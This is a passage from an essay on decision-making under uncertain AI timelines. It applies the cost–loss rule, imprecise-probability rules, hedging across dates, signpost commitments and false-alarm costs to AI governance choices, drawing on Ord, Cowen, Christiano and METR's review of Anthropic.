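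Cowen also had a better argument, which Alexander didn't answer. He thought that a long period of stability was ending whatever anyone did about AI, so a country that held back would give up the benefits without becoming safer. He saw no prospect of an international agreement and didn't want China to take the lead. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) says that people who worry about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Someone can accept these claims about the downsides of caution and still think an early transition quite likely.

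### Two ways to misuse a wide forecast

Ord describes two related mistakes in Forethought. One is that of a mayor who ignores a 20% chance of an eruption. The other is that of a minister who hears that AI could transform society in two years or in thirty, and who may pick the date that suits the government because experts find it credible. The minister's mistake is to disregard the other dates, which the evidence can't rule out either.

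The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Waiting is often sensible, but Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the most hurried responses will be possible. For example, if a government needs 18 months to build a response and gets clear proof only six months before the transition, its response will be a year late.

### When is it worth preparing?

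Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution. Suppose preparing costs c, and prevents a loss of L if the event happens. If the event has probability p, preparing prevents an expected loss of p × L, so it is worth the cost when

p > c / L

Under the cost–loss rule, a plan is worth carrying out if the probability of the loss is greater than the plan's cost divided by the loss it would prevent (c/L). For a plan that costs $50 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss in an early transition, c/L is 5%. The expected saving is $100 million if the chance of an early transition is 10%, and $500 million if it is 50%. Both exceed the plan's cost, so the plan is worthwhile under either forecast. Kokotajlo and Erdil can therefore both favour preparing even though they disagree about the chance of an early intelligence explosion.

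Under this rule, an early transition can be ruled out for practical purposes when its probability is below c/L. A probability of 1% is low enough to ignore when c/L is 5%, but not when a plan costs $5 million and c/L is 0.5%. A sceptic who puts the chance at 1% or 2% should still pay for the cheaper plan.

L is the loss that the preparation *prevents*, which may be much less than the total loss. If the $50 million plan has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold doubles to 10%. Some preparations are useful whatever happens. Better computer security at AI companies also keeps out ordinary thieves, and if that is worth $30 million, the net cost is $20 million and the threshold falls from 5% to 2%.

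Some measures change the probability of disaster. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how people build AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A measure that cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 10% to 4% would be worth up to $60 million.

People with different forecasts should make the same choice about a measure only when their probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. Suppose a second measure costs $300 million and would prevent another $1 billion of losses if the transition came early. Its threshold is 30%, so someone who gives an early transition a 50% chance should pay for both measures, while someone who gives it a 10% chance should pay only for the first.

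### Deciding with a range

A minister may have only a range of probabilities, such as 2% to 25%, which is called imprecise probability. The 5% threshold lies inside this range. Without the $50 million plan, the expected loss is between $20 million and $250 million, so the decision depends on how the minister deals with the range.

*Expected value* requires a single probability. Weighting the two ends of the range equally gives a probability of 13.5%, or an expected loss of $135 million, so the plan is worth buying. The minister would reject it only if they gave the upper end less than about 13% of the weight.

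*The worst-case rule* is to choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Preparing costs $50 million at either end of the range, while not preparing could cost $250 million, so preparing is the better choice under this rule.

*The regret rule* picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice is than the best choice for the true probability. Preparing costs $30 million more than not preparing if that probability is 2%, but $200 million less if it is 25%. The rule therefore also favours the plan.

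All three rules give the same answer here, but they would not for a more expensive plan. The table also includes versions of the last two rules that use only the possible outcomes, not their probabilities.

| Rule | Most it would pay to prevent a $1 billion loss |
|---|---|
| Expected value, equal weight on 2% and 25% | $135 million |
| Worst case within the range | $250 million |
| Smallest regret within the range | $135 million |
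| Worst case, ignoring probabilities | $1 billion |
| Smallest regret, ignoring probabilities | $500 million |

The last two rows would be the same for a one in a trillion event, so anyone who uses those versions has to prepare for every disaster that somebody can imagine. A rule that uses the range avoids this, though the worst-case rule still depends entirely on the upper end, which often has the least evidence behind it.

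The worst-case rule does not always favour caution either. Suppose the measure is a long delay to AI development, which could itself cause an expected loss of up to $400 million because medicines arrive late or a rival gets ahead. The rule then favours carrying on, where the worst-case expected loss is $250 million. Cowen's argument has this form, and judging it requires an estimate of the loss from delay.

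Ord warned in July 2026 against choosing plans by the regret one expects to feel. Someone who spends four years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete may feel foolish, but the project could still have been the best choice when they started it.

### What an early date does to long projects

Projects that take years can still be worth starting when an early transition can't be ruled out. Ord once hesitated to write his book *The Precipice* because AGI might be too close, and after it came out he thought there was no time for another. He has since changed his mind. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. Even if its arrival would make the book worthless, that chance lowers the book's expected value by only about 20%.

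A five-year project therefore has to be only 1.25 times as good as a project that is sure to finish in time. Under Kokotajlo's March forecast, which had a median in 2030, it would have needed to be a little more than twice as good. For someone who gives an 80% chance of arrival within five years, it would have to be five times as good. That is demanding, but Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

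Many projects also do some good before they end. If a five-year project delivers its benefits evenly and the hazard rate is constant, a 1 in 5 chance that the transition arrives within those five years reduces the expected benefit by only about 10%.

Still, one reason to favour work that pays off soon is that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so each person's contribution may count for more. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. When Allan Dafoe told him about "AI governance" ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their advice.

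### Spreading effort across dates

Planning only for the most likely date would be a mistake. In Kokotajlo's March forecast, the most likely presidential term was the one that begins in January 2029, but it had only a 35% chance. By that forecast, a plan that works only in that term has a 65% chance of failing.

Ord extends his volcano example to show what to do instead. If the eruption comes within a year, the town has no time to build defences and needs an evacuation plan. If it comes in ten years, the town has time to build earthworks to divert the lava. The mayor should start on both the evacuation plan and the earthworks.

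How much to spend on preparing for each possible date depends on how quickly extra money loses its effect. Suppose a government gives an early date a 20% chance and a late one 80%, and each doubling of the money spent on either does the same amount of good if that date turns out to be right. The best split of the money is then also 20% and 80%. If a doubling does twice as much good for the early date, because so little is ready for it, the early share rises to a third. This is hedging in Ord's sense, which means putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify. If extra money never lost its effect, the government should spend everything on the late date.

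Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little against an early date. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety err in the other direction, and may be betting on an early date rather than only hedging against it. Each person doesn't have to prepare for every date. Someone well placed to act this year can do that while someone else spends a decade building an institution, provided people don't all bet on the same date.

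Work that assumes a late transition should also depend less on present circumstances. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies may be different, unemployment may be in double digits, and voters may want far stricter rules than they do now. Ord therefore advises against compromising one's principles to please the people who run governments and companies today.

### Commitments tied to signs

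Some measures are too expensive to take now but would be worthwhile if an early transition became more likely. A government or company can decide in advance which sign would justify them and commit to acting when it appears. This requires choosing a sign that should appear early enough to leave time to act, and preparing the response beforehand, rather than waiting for certainty.

With a 10% chance of an early transition, the measure that costs $300 million and prevents a $1 billion loss isn't worth buying now. Suppose a warning sign would appear in time to act in 80% of the cases in which the transition is coming, and in 10% of the cases in which it isn't. The sign then has a 17% chance of appearing, and if it does, the chance of a transition rises to about 47%. Buying the measure only if the sign appears costs $51 million on average and prevents $80 million of expected losses. If the sign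 appeared in time in only 40% of the cases in which the transition is coming, the figures would be $39 million and $40 million, and committing to act on the sign would hardly be worthwhile.

A useful sign therefore has to be early, reliable and hard to dispute. Anthropic's experience this year shows how difficult that is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for doubled progress, and shortly afterwards, on 10 November, declared that it had. It also found that its newest released model falls short, but called this finding "uncertain".

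Evidence can remain ambiguous even after independent evaluators review it. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to interpret it. One response is to act when a threshold crossing is plausible instead of waiting for proof. This gains time but produces more false alarms.

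Zinner asks what the declaration changes about how Anthropic develops AI. A threshold is useful for decisions only if it is tied to an action that will be possible when the threshold is reached. Christiano doubts that it will be. He told Patel, in the interview that Mowshowitz summarises, that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice that things are going wrong and respond. He also fears that if a company held back a very powerful system for safety reasons, someone would steal it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, therefore leans towards slowing down now, to gain time to build the safeguards and oversight that a later slowdown would require.

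One can accept his point about the brakes without supporting an immediate slowdown. Secure data centres, trained inspectors and legal powers all take time to put in place, so a government that intends to act on a warning sign has to fund them before the sign appears. Forecasts may give little notice, since Lifland and colleagues changed theirs substantially in less than three months.

### The price of a false alarm

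If people prepare for an early transition and it doesn't come, they lose more than the money they spent. Researchers may have abandoned good long-term projects for worse short-term ones. Governments may have passed bad laws in a hurry. The people who gave the warning may be ignored the next time they give one.

Let f be the extra cost of a false alarm. Preparing now costs c in every case and f as well if the transition doesn't come, so it is worthwhile when

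p > (c + f) / (L + f)

If the $50 million plan would do a further $100 million of damage in a false alarm, the threshold rises from 5% to about 14%. A forecast of 10% no longer justifies the plan, though one of 50% still does.

Ord gives American export controls on AI chips as an example of a policy made with an early date in mind. The White House knew while drafting them that they might encourage China to build its own chip industry, but according to Ord it was focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to catch up, and the controls may have helped it get ahead.

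The credibility lost through false alarms is harder to estimate. When a perfectly calibrated warning gives an event a 20% chance, the event fails to happen four times out of five, and the public may count each of those as a mistake. Ord fears that if the transition doesn't come until 2035, people who warned of AI's dangers may by then have lost much of their influence. A false alarm in 2027 is a real possibility, since the data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* show that AI still does far worse on real research tasks than the most alarming forecasts imply. Mowshowitz advises against plans that fail if 2027 passes without a transition, and equally against plans that need more time than a 2027 transition would allow.

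The size of f depends on the measure. An unpublicized contingency plan does almost no harm if nobody needs it, and a temporary rule can expire. A public declaration that AGI will arrive next year, or a law that is hard to repeal, can do lasting damage. For a given forecast, it makes sense to take quiet and reversible measures first and to ask for more evidence before taking public or hard-to-reverse ones.

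### Is a better forecast worth having?

One campaigner for a pause in AI development thinks people spend far too much time on timelines. The campaigner argues that the risk has been high and close enough to act on for years, and that a plan that changes with every new model was already too fragile. The campaigner has seen people drop projects that would have been most useful in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. These people acted as if work counted only if it finished before their median date for the transition.

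The cost–loss rule partly supports this. Suppose a minister thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 2% or 25%, and could pay researchers to find out which. For the $300 million measure, the answer is worth nothing, because neither figure would justify buying it. For the $50 million plan, it is worth $15 million on average, because half the time the minister would drop the plan and save $30 million. But if a false alarm would cost a further $100 million, the plan's threshold would be about 14%, in the middle of the range, and the answer would be worth about $62 million, more than the plan itself costs.

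Forecasts can also change what other people do. A critic replied to the campaigner that most of the people who will make the important decisions, including those in government, don't yet believe that very powerful AI could arrive within a decade, and that careful forecasts have helped get their attention. The campaigner answered that forecasts create panic and lead people to quibble about dates.

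The campaigner considers a pause a good policy under a wide range of timelines. It may well be, but a pause would have far greater downsides than a contingency plan, so justifying it requires a higher probability of an early transition, unless it also prevents a much larger loss. People who agree that the plan is justified whether that probability is 10% or 50% could still reasonably disagree about the pause.
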